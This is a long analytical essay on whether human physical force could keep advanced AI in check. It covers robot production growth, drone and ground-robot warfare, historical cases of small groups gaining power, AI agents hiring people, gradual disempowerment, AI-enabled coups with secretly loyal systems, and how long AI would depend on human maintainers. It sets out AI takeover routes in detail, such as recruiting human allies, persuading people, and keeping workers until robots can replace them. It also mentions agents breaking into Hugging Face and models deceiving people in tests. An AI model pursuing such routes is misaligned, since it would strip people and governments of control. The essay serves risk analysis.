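| Starting stock | Doublings to 8 billion | Time if T = 2 years | Time if T = 1 year | Time if T = 6 months |
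|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54,000 | 17.2 | 34 years | 17 years | 8.6 years |
| 100,000 | 16.3 | 33 years | 16 years | 8.1 years |
| 1,000,000 | 13.0 | 26 years | 13 years | 6.5 years |

The final date depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting stock. Tesla or AgiBot could build a million robots next year and bring that date forward by only about four doubling times. Today's doubling time is a poor guide to the future one. On Counterpoint's figures, the stock grew from 16,000 to 38,000 in the first half of 2026, a doubling time of under five months, and from 38,000 to 54,000 in the third quarter, a doubling time of about six months.

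Small industries often grow this fast by taking workers, parts and money from large ones. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, four doublings in four years, largely by drawing on the car industry and on people who had been doing other things. They could not have kept up that pace for another ten years. Forecasters already expect growth in humanoid shipments to slow. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030, after growth of nearly 95 per cent a year, a doubling time of slightly over a year.

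### The industrial explosion

A robot industry that had used up what other industries could spare would have to produce its own inputs, including its workers, to keep doubling. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the Oxford research institute Forethought describe how this could happen in three stages. AI first directs human workers and raises physical output perhaps tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with present-day technology the whole system of robots and factories could copy itself about once a year. In the last stage, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. This last estimate relies on comparisons with living things and is by far the most speculative.

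Damon Binder, who studies risks from AI at the funder Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure for the second stage from official statistics in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder uses the American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list the machines and buildings each industry uses. Binder removes the limit on labour by treating robots and chips as two more products that the economy makes, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together. At that rate, output doubles roughly every year. Today's economy grows much more slowly, mainly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and because there would be nobody to work in extra factories.

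In a simplified version, let ρ be the value of new equipment that an automated economy can produce in a year, after replacing what wears out, as a share of the equipment it already has. If it reinvests a share *s* of this, then

T = ln 2 / (s × ρ)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. With ρ at 0.83 and everything reinvested, the doubling time is ten months. If half goes to people in the form of houses, food and other goods, it is 20 months, the figure that Binder gives for an economy that reinvests half its output.

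Construction delays lengthen this, because a factory adds nothing until somebody finishes it. When new equipment takes τ years to come into use, the growth rate *g* has to satisfy

g × e^(gτ) = s × ρ

The ten-month doubling time would rise to about 17 months if everything took a year to build, and to about 26 months if everything took three years, as TSMC's first factory in Arizona did. Binder includes construction delays and still finds a doubling time well under two years. This is plausible because most machines take far less than three years to make.

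Several objections concern particular inputs. Binder replies that mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would hardly slow the rest. But minerals could still be slow to obtain. New mines commonly take more than a decade to go from discovery to production, and an economy that doubles every year would grow about a thousandfold in a decade. Existing mines could expand sooner, and AI might speed up exploration and planning, but blasting and moving rock would still take time.

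According to Binder, limits on energy supply would slow growth but not stop it. Cheap oil would run out after a few doublings. An economy that relied on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead would take closer to two years to double. During the transition from today's economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second time.

Chip supply could limit a robot industry's growth more than chip prices would. Binder calculates that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate. However, only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it relies on thousands of specialised suppliers. A robot industry could pay ten times the usual price and still have to wait for chips. It could use older, simpler chips in the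 robots themselves, as long as the robots did not need to run the most capable models on board.

Skilled labour may run short as well. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the remaining one. This holds if the remaining task is simple, but a former lorry driver would need years of training to repair the machines that make chips, which would delay growth. None of these calculations account for the separate uncertainty over whether factories could ever run without people.

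In an interview with Forethought, Binder argued that competition makes restraint unstable, since a country that refused to automate would fall behind one that automated. This is a reason to expect fast growth, but it also implies that governments would be in charge of much of it. Growth rates can be used to estimate how quickly factories could produce weapons, but not who would control those weapons. If two rival states both doubled their output every year, the one that was two years ahead would produce four times as much as the other. An AI system would gain the same advantage over people only if it controlled the factories and people either did not notice or could no longer take the factories back.

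Robot production could grow faster in the early years than the simple formula implies, because converting car factories would skip the first several doublings. The world's carmakers build roughly 90 million vehicles a year, and a humanoid uses similar parts in much smaller amounts. Binder expects robot production to go from near zero to tens of millions within a few years of AI becoming able to do all human cognitive work. Inputs that are slow to expand, such as mines and power stations, would delay later doublings.

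### Numbers against individual strength

How many robots would it take to outfight people if each robot were weaker than a soldier? Frederick Lanchester, a British car and aircraft engineer, published a theory in 1914 that gives an answer. Suppose that Blue has *B* fighters and Red has *R*. Each Blue fighter puts Red fighters out of action at a rate *b*, and each Red fighter does the same to Blue at a rate *r* (not the research return of the same name). The two sides then shrink according to

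dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB

Dividing one equation by the other gives bB dB = rR dR, which means that the quantity

bB² − rR²

stays the same throughout the battle. Blue wins if it is positive and Red wins if it is negative. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, a result known as Lanchester's square law. Numbers count twice because a larger side both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

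If Blue's fighters are four times as good, with b = 4 and r = 1, then 100 of them have a strength of 4 × 100² = 40,000. Red matches that with 200 fighters, since 200² = 40,000. With 300 fighters, Red wins and has √(90,000 − 40,000), or about 224, left.

The law assumes that every fighter can see and hit every opponent and moves on to a new target as soon as one falls. It also assumes that nobody runs away, hides or receives reinforcements. These conditions don't hold in hand-to-hand fighting, because only a few attackers can reach a defender at once. Lanchester thought that a side's strength then equals the quality of its fighters multiplied by their number. Under this linear law, 100 fighters who are each four times as good as their 300 opponents win with 25 left. Individual strength therefore matters more in hand-to-hand fighting than in a battle with guns.

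Under the square law, a smaller force can also improve its chances by fighting its enemy one part at a time. Lanchester's example was Nelson's plan for the battle of Trafalgar, which assumed 40 British ships against 46. If the ships were equal and all fought at once, the British would have lost. Nelson meant to send 32 ships against half of the enemy line while 8 delayed the other half, and by the square law the British would then have won narrowly. People facing a larger number of robots might use the same tactic if the robots were scattered and could not move quickly.

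Historical evidence for the square law is mixed. In 1954 J. H. Engel fitted it closely to American losses on Iwo Jima, but he had no daily figures for the Japanese, so he could test only the American side. In 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes compared several versions of the law with daily data from Kursk and the Ardennes and found that none fitted well or did consistently better than the others. Terrain, surprise, supplies and morale affected those battles too much for two constant rates to describe them. The law is more useful for explaining why numbers can matter than for predicting who will win.

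With that caution, the square law suggests that robots would not need to number 8 billion. About 20 million people serve full-time in the world's armed forces. If a robot fighter were a quarter as good as a soldier, 40 million robots would be an even match for them. Reaching 40 million would take nine and a half doublings of today's stock, compared with 17 to reach 8 billion. Real soldiers also have artillery, aircraft and nuclear weapons, and a robot army would need its own versions or a way to disable the soldiers' weapons.

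### Cheap drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the clearest recent case of numbers beating individual strength. The typical weapon is a small drone with four propellers, a camera and an explosive charge. A pilot watches its video feed and steers it into the target. It costs about 500 dollars, and a person could break it with a stick. Ukrainian officials say the country produced more than two million drones of all kinds in 2024.

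Individually these drones are poor weapons. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, reported in 2025 that between 60 and 80 per cent of them failed to reach their targets. Small drones nevertheless accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. If each drone has a 20 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one in ten does so is

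1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

and ten drones cost about 5,000 dollars, whereas a modern tank costs several million. Destroying the tank often takes more than one hit, but an army can afford to send many more than ten.

Jamming, nets and bad weather stop many drones, and Watling and Reynolds found that drones worked best alongside artillery. Both armies had many drones, so neither could use them to win quickly. Still, a force of machines would gain little from copying the human body when a cheap, fragile drone can disable a tank. Counting only humanoid robots leaves out the machines that are most dangerous now.

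Most drones need a trained pilot each, which has limited how many either army can fly. Software would remove that limit. An AI model that could fly one drone could be copied to fly as many as there were chips to run it, either on board or over a radio link, and the copies would need no further training. Whoever controlled the model would then be limited by the number of drones, and two million a year is already a large supply.

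## Why the physically stronger side does not always rule

Many times in history, a physically weaker side has ruled a stronger one. These cases contradict premise 4 of the argument from force, which is that whoever can destroy a thing controls it. Usually the stronger side could not act together, or the weaker side persuaded some of the stronger side's members to obey. AI systems might gain power over people in similar ways, and robot armies could help a few people gain power over everyone else.

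### Apes and the gorilla problem

Chimpanzees are stronger than people for their size, though by less than their reputation suggests. Tests in the 1920s suggested they were three to four times as strong as men of the same weight, but *The evolution of human fatigue resistance* advises scepticism because the methods were poor and nobody has replicated the result. *Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes* describes a pulling test in which five chimpanzees outperformed 42 people by almost two to one. In 2017 Matthew O'Neill and colleagues measured single chimpanzee muscle fibres and used a computer model of whole muscles to calculate that chimpanzee muscle produces about 1.35 times as much force and power in movement as human muscle of the same size. Chimpanzees have more fast fibres than humans, who have more of the slow fibres that resist fatigue.

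Chimpanzees' and gorillas' strength has not protected them from people. Fewer than 300,000 chimpanzees probably remain in the wild, because people hunt them and clear their forests. Mountain gorillas fell to about 250 in the early 1980s and have since recovered to more than 1,000, because people decided to guard them and treat their injuries. The gorillas' strength had little to do with either the decline or the recovery.

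In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell uses the name "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. The comparison is useful against premise 4, but it is a poor guide to what AI will do. Apes did not design humans, and they could not choose human goals, test early humans before releasing them, or look inside human brains. AI developers can do something like all of these. Russell's remedy, building machines that stay unsure of their objective, relies on this advantage. How much the advantage helps depends on whether such methods work, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI could test and inspect them.

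Intelligence took a very long time to give humans power over apes. People with brains like ours shared Africa with gorillas for perhaps 200,000 years before they could decide what happened to the gorillas. That power came from guns, roads, farms and large populations, which people developed by passing on knowledge over many generations. A brilliant person alone in a forest would be no match for a gorilla. An isolated AI system may be similarly limited, but today's models start with much of what humanity has written and can run in very large numbers.

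### Hobbes, La Boétie and Hume

Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by secret plotting or by joining with others. He concluded that without a government nobody is safe, however strong. His observation is also a problem for premise 4, because if the power to destroy were enough for control, nearly everyone would control everyone else.

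The French judge Étienne de La Boétie asked how one man, often a feeble one, could dominate a million in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote as a young man around 1550. He pointed out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and that the other eyes that spy for him and hands that strike for him belong to his subjects. He argued that they could free themselves without fighting the tyrant, by resolving to "serve no more."

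La Boétie gave two main reasons why people go on serving a tyrant. Those born under his rule take it for granted, and many people profit from it. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand under the six hundred. Each of them has something to lose if the tyrant falls, so a man with no unusual strength can command thousands of strong men.

David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that rulers have only opinion to support them, because force is "always on the side of the governed". By opinion he meant people's beliefs that the government has a right to rule, that it protects their property, and that they would do no better under another. Fear could not be the original source of a ruler's power, because a tyrant's own "bodily force can reach but a small way", and he can frighten people only if others already obey him.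 A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

These writers were discussing people who ruled other people. An AI system may never persuade anyone that it has a right to rule, but it would not necessarily need to, because Hume's "opinion of interest" requires only that people expect to be worse off if they change the arrangement.

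### Why the many hesitate

People who all want a ruler gone may still fail to remove him, because each is safe only if enough others join in. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much can depend on one person. In his example of a crowd of 100, one person will start a riot alone, another will join once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who will join only after the other 99. The first person starts, and everyone else follows in turn.

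If the person who needed to see one rioter is replaced by someone who needs to see two, the first person starts, nobody follows, and he is arrested. This crowd is as strong as the original one and almost as angry, but it does not riot. Rulers exploit this by punishing whoever moves first and by stopping people from finding out how many others agree with them.

Large populations do sometimes act against their rulers, and quickly. On 9 October 1989, after several weeks of smaller demonstrations, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The security forces held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Someone who argues that humans could control AI by force could fairly say that people might tolerate dangerous AI for years and still turn against it in a week.

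But they would face the same difficulty deciding when to start. The fear of falling behind competitors, which Vermeer gave as a reason not to use a kill switch, also gives each company or government a reason to wait for the others, even if all would prefer to stop together. They would also need people to obey them, since a minister who orders a shutdown depends on technicians to carry it out.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

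A weaker side can also recruit part of the stronger one. In the 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued that small groups have conquered much larger societies with only a modest lead in technology. He was disputing the view that an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined.

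Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. Between 1507 and 1515 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took Hormuz, Goa and Malacca, three of the most important ports on Indian Ocean trade routes, with at most a few thousand men at a time. Kokotajlo attributed these conquests to better weapons and ships, but also to cunning, experience and skill at exploiting local politics.

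Historians attribute much of the Spanish success against the Aztecs and Incas to disease and local allies. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520, and Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* rates it as important to the city's fall as military resources and strategy. Matthew Restall argued in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that the familiar story of a handful of Spaniards defeating an empire leaves out most of the people who fought. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities joined the Spanish in the siege. Pizarro reached the Inca empire just after a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother, which followed an epidemic that probably killed their father.

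Kokotajlo answered, correctly, that disease did not help Afonso, but Afonso took ports that he could supply and defend from the sea, and he never ruled India. The choice of cases also makes conquerors look more successful than they were overall. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 and led about 300 men inland. Only four members of the expedition reached Mexico, eight years later. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

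The historians' reply weakens the claim that a small lead in technology is enough, but it strengthens the case against premise 4, because it means that most of the force that defeated the Aztecs was not Spanish. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to join Cortés, since he was useful against their enemies, the Aztecs. They won, and Spain gave them privileges, but they then lived under Spanish rule for three centuries along with the people they had helped defeat. An AI system that offered one country an advantage over another might find allies for similar reasons. It would not have the ships that kept bringing Cortés men and supplies, though it might make more copies of itself.

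### Hiring people

AI agents can already pay people to do physical work for them. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post and pay for job advertisements without using a browser. Semafor reported that the jobs included counting pigeons in Washington for 30 dollars an hour, and that an agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more. The site had more than 11,000 advertisements at the time of that report. The company says in its profile on the website of the investor Y Combinator that it is also running trials, including an AI-managed laundromat.

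Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 jobs visible on the site on 20 February. About a third (99) were posted through channels meant for software. This does not prove that an AI chose to post them, since a person can write a program that posts jobs. A few looked more independent of human direction, such as those from an account named after a coding assistant, which was handing out parts of a larger task.

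The site had far more willing workers than real jobs. The 303 advertisements drew nearly 51,000 applications, but the site listed only 37 as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker hired. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing.

The workers also could not tell who employed them. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that used the software channels. Mehta and Deshkumar found jobs that involved creating fraudulent accounts, impersonating people and scouting locations. Half of all the jobs paid 25 dollars or less per worker. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 suspicious advertisements with one false alarm, but the site had none. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that a good filter would have to recognise when harmless-looking steps are dangerous in combination.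 It also warns against generalising from one site in its first weeks.

A stranger can get people to commit serious crimes, as well as run errands, for small payments. In March 2024 a group of young men set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Their organiser, Dylan Earl, had taken instructions from Russia's Wagner group over the messaging service Telegram. An AI could send such messages just as easily. But the police caught Earl and several of the men, and an AI that recruited people this way on a large scale would leave many witnesses.

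### Persuading people and becoming useful to them

Persuasion costs less than wages, and some evidence suggests that AI is good at it. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that Americans who believed a conspiracy theory believed it about 20 per cent less, on average, after a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The model argued for the truth with real evidence, so the study doesn't show that an AI could persuade people to believe a lie or to fight for one.

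People who depend on an AI may oppose shutting it down without the AI having to persuade them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested that they had lost a friend or a working partner, and within days the company gave paying customers access to it again. GPT-4o had done nothing to prevent its removal, and OpenAI could have kept it switched off. OpenAI faced only annoyed customers, but a hospital or a power company that could no longer work without its AI would have a much stronger reason to object to a shutdown.

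### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people might also lose control without any AI trying to take it. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to run them. A government that treats its population too badly loses taxes, soldiers and officials, and a company that nobody will work for has to close. If AI can do all this work, institutions can neglect people with much less harm to themselves, even if every law stays the same.

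The process could start with ordinary competition. A company replaces some of its staff with AI because AI is cheaper, and its rivals have to follow. As wages shrink, more of the government's revenue comes from companies that run on AI, so ministers have more reason to please those companies than before and less reason to please voters. Officials also hand over administration and policing to AI and need less cooperation from the public. AI produces more of what people read and watch, which influences how they vote. Each change makes the others easier. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of human influence could be permanent, and that people might even die if resources no longer went to keeping them alive.

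Force would have no obvious target, as in the takeovers that Adam Bales calls disenfranchisement. Anyone who bombed the data centres would be attacking the source of most people's income.

The evidence that rulers treat people better when they need them is mixed. Oil-rich states are a useful test because their governments can live on oil revenue and need less from taxpayers. In 2001, Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over much longer periods and found no such effect on average. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that people build beforehand may survive even when the state needs less from its citizens.

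In a comment on the paper, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that this would happen if developers could make each AI system reliably do what its designers intended at little extra cost. People could then ask their AI systems to warn them of the danger and protect their interests. This is a serious objection, but it may underestimate competition, because a company that got such a warning would still have reason to wait for its rivals to slow down first.

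Critics can also point out that people who don't work can still have power. Pensioners have a lot of influence in most democracies, and shareholders receive income from what they own. But pensions and shares have value only while courts and governments enforce the rules, and those institutions ultimately rely on police officers and soldiers, who are still human.

### Robot soldiers in Ukraine and China

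Ukraine has gone furthest in using robots on the ground, mostly to carry supplies and rescue the wounded. *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports that the country's defence ministry counted 7,511 such missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. The monthly total doubled about every four months.

In *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, Bidochko (2026) reports that combat accounted for only 2 per cent of ground-robot tasks in one leading brigade. The machines often fail, but no one dies when one is lost. When a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, the enemy destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back.

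Armed robots are becoming more common too. In July 2026, an uncrewed boat delivered a ground robot with a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting to a Russian-held shore, where the robot opened fire. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes a larger attack that Russian drones defeated. Most of these machines still have human operators who could in principle refuse to fire, but the operators sit far from the fighting, and one operator may eventually direct many robots.

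China is planning for humanoid soldiers. *From dance floor to war* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and other documents. Two days after the robot games in Beijing, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army called on researchers to move new technology for robotic "combatants" from laboratories to training grounds faster. A 2025 study from a military university described a scenario in which six robots help troops clear a building room by room, using equipment that might exist in five to ten years. Another article in the same newspaper discussed letting robots fire on living targets that a human had verified.

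Reuters found no evidence that China had deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit, and it described the robots as unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. *포복하고 늑대로봇과 협업"...中, 휴머노이드 병사 공개* (박, 2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that Chinese state television had shown newer footage of an adult-sized humanoid in a helmet and body armour crawling across a test range and working with three four-legged robots. The footage doesn't change Reuters' findings, and it is unknown whether any combat unit has such a humanoid. A person also stays in charge of some Chinese models. Human operators can control the Fuxi humanoid's movements remotely in real time, according to Global Times' *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026).

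The US Army has its own competition for "militarized humanoid capabilities". But a Taiwanese defence researcher told Baptista that four-legged, tracked or wheeled robots would generally be cheaper for simple supply and scouting missions. An army could therefore replace many of its soldiers long before humanoids can fight well.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Hobbes asked in *Behemoth*, his history of the English civil war, what could make people obey the laws if they did not know their duty. "An army, you will say," he wrote. "But what shall force the army?" Until now, a ruler has had to persuade, pay or frighten soldiers to get them to obey, and sometimes soldiers have refused.

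On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. The lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, which lasted about six hours. Refusal doesn't always prevent violence. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities jailed him, and other units opened fire.

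Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. A leader whose robots and AI officials did the work of human soldiers and officials would no longer need the cooperation of the thousands of people La Boétie described.

As a rough illustration, suppose a coup plot needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If one person controls machines that can do the work of all 20 units, the plot needs only that person. Real commanders do not decide independently because they watch one another, which is also why a few early refusals can stop a coup.

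Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Leaders might deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them rather than to the law. Someone who helps develop the systems might give them a secret loyalty, which could pass to later systems if AI helps to design its successors. Or a small group might have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking. The group could then build its own forces, perhaps without needing the existing army.

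The argument from force treats humans as one side. If a president or the head of an AI company commanded an army of obedient robots, humans would still be physically dominant in a sense, since that person could have any of the robots destroyed, but everyone else would have lost control. A rogue AI that took over the robots' software would control the same army, which would have no human soldiers who might change their minds.

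The danger of a coup depends on how much of an army is automated and who controls the software. Militaries buy new systems slowly and have good reason to distrust ones they cannot fully test. For many years there may still be enough human soldiers to resist a coup, and AI could help them detect one. But a plotter doesn't need to replace the whole army if a small robot force can seize the capital before anyone responds.

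### Keeping control in several hands

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI developers and governments agree on rules against helping with coups and build those rules into AI systems. They say military AI should follow the law and refuse orders to overthrow the government, as a good officer would. They also say developers should check their models for secret loyalties, protect them against tampering, and let outsiders check how employees and senior managers use the most capable ones.

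They also want to keep any one group from controlling too much. Developers could share powerful capabilities with several independent institutions, and armies could buy AI from more than one company. Parliaments and courts could oversee the largest AI projects. No single official should be able to direct enough robots to seize power. If five independent officials had to approve a large deployment, and each had a 30 per cent chance of joining a plot, all five would join only about once in 400 attempts. Requiring their approval would restore part of the protection that thousands of soldiers provide now, though in practice the officials might not be independent, since one president might have appointed all five.

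These measures have a drawback. Robots that always obey give their commander complete control of them, but if they can refuse, people have to trust their judgement about which orders are lawful. Human soldiers present the same problem, but one soldier's bad judgement does not automatically spread to the rest of the army, whereas thousands of robots running the same model could all make the same mistake at once. This is another reason for armies to buy from several developers.

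## How long machines need human labour

An AI system that gained power over people would still need many of them to keep it running. Machines cannot yet fuel, repair or replace themselves, so one that killed or defied its maintainers would soon fail. Butler made this point in 1863, and it is still the best argument that humans have a physical advantage, because people would only have to stop work, without winning a fight or finding every copy of the system's weights.

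### What would fail, and when

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra of METR guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Her opponent, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, accepts the figure. AI systems could run much longer without some of these workers than without others. The table gives rough estimates of what would happen if everyone in a given job stopped working at once.

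| Work | First serious effect on AI | What delays it |
|---|---|---|
| Running power stations and grids | Hours to days | Automatic controls, then batteries and diesel at the data centre |
| Delivering fuel and spare parts | Days to weeks | Stocks on site |
| Maintaining cooling systems | Weeks to months | Spare pumps and fans |
| Repairing network cables | Months to years | Alternative routes |
| Replacing failed servers | Months to years | Spare capacity |
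| Making chips | No growth within months, decline over years | Chips already installed |
| Mining | Months to years | Stockpiles, recycling |

Electricity is the most urgent need. Grid operators have to match supply to demand continuously, coal stations need a constant supply of fuel, and after a fault someone often has to inspect a line before reconnecting it. Without human workers, most grids would probably fail within days, though an area with hydroelectric dams might keep its power for weeks. According to *AI for AI* (2026), data centres used 4.8 per cent of American electricity in 2025, up from 1.9 per cent in 2018. An AI system would therefore need to keep only a twentieth of the power stations running, if it could also maintain the lines and the fuel supply.

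Computers need less maintenance than the power supply does. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel cylinder and left them on the seabed off Orkney for two years. They failed at one-eighth the rate of similar servers on land. AI chips run under heavier loads and break more often. Meta reported in 2024 that a training run on 16,384 chips had 220 faults in the chips or their memory in 54 days, a rate equal to about 9 per cent of the chips a year. If every fault were permanent and nobody replaced anything, half the chips would still be working after seven years.

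### Lee's case that AI lacks hands

Lee first set out his argument in May 2023 in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, published in Understanding AI. He accepted that AI might become far more intelligent than people, but denied that intelligence alone would let it take over the world. He argued that it would also need workers, infrastructure and raw materials, and that a rogue AI would start with none of these. In his account, as in the history of people and gorillas, human power comes from large societies. He stressed that these societies contain thousands of kinds of specialist, each relying on tools that other specialists make.

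Electricity and the internet depend on repair staff whom customers rarely see, so both look automatic. Lee wrote that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop, along with any AI that relied on it. Few if any robots could mend an overhead power line or replace a failing server, and robots also need people to repair them.

He also described a 2015 attack in which hackers cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians. Utility workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers, but no software can yet run a grid without people.

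Some readers objected that an AI could earn money online and hire the people it needed. In his replies on Understanding AI, Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the mental labour of a million workers. He argued that it would still need permits for its factories, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Its recruits would work out what they were building, and some would tell the government. If the AI chose a remote island instead, it would need a port and an airport before work on the factory could start.

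This is a strong reply to the idea of a secret robot army, but a weaker one to the idea of an AI taking over robots and factories that governments and companies have built openly. Lee agreed with one reader that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He wanted people to keep control of the physical world, for example by running power plants on separate networks with human staff on site. His argument therefore supports premise 2 only as long as people follow that advice.

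### RAND's study of extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, examined whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find one. Vermeer describes the results in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

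Even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Disease is harder to rule out as a cause of human extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves.

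The third scenario was deliberate global heating. A few hundred million tonnes of the most powerful greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic the world produces each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report called this "a true extinction threat", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), though the team could not say what part AI would play in it.

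In every scenario, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough
- the ability to survive without human maintainers.

The last requirement is the most precise version of the argument that machines need human labour. An AI that released a plague would lose its power supply and its technicians as the plague spread, and could not then hunt down the survivors. But the need for maintainers would not necessarily deter an AI that didn't care about its own survival, or one that misjudged how long it could last. Such an AI might kill billions of people even if it failed to cause extinction. The other requirements are less reassuring than this one, since AI systems already deceive people in some tests.

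The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about such dangers, replied that extinction was the wrong test. Conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could then take as long as it needed to pursue any other goal, including human extinction.

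The Rotterdam figure understates the force involved, because the Germans already had an army in the country and were threatening to bomb other cities. But the reply is right that an AI could take control first, keep its human maintainers at work, and build their replacements later. RAND's study makes sudden extinction look unlikely for now, but it is much weaker evidence against an AI takeover.

### Self-sufficiency and the forecasts

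In January 2026, Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that an AI population would be self-sufficient if the AIs could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human died. They would have to maintain their power stations and buildings, and eventually mine quartz, make chips from it and find new materials as old ones ran out. They would also need enough robots already in place to do this work. AI that could run a power station in principle would not count if people still did the work and there were too few robots to take over.

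In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra pointed out that machines can do most of the work in an industry and still be unable to do it alone. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without modern machinery, but they would fall by 100 per cent without people, because the tractors would stand still. She says this is true of every major industry today. That AI does 90 per cent of some job is therefore little evidence that it could manage without the people who do the rest.

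Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could arrive within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra suspects that poor control software holds humanoids back more than poor bodies do, in which case better AI would make existing robots useful quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough, especially the hands, and break too often. He expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a prototype with all the necessary human abilities and hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots. His example is Starship's delivery robots, which worked well on a university campus six years ago and still aren't common.

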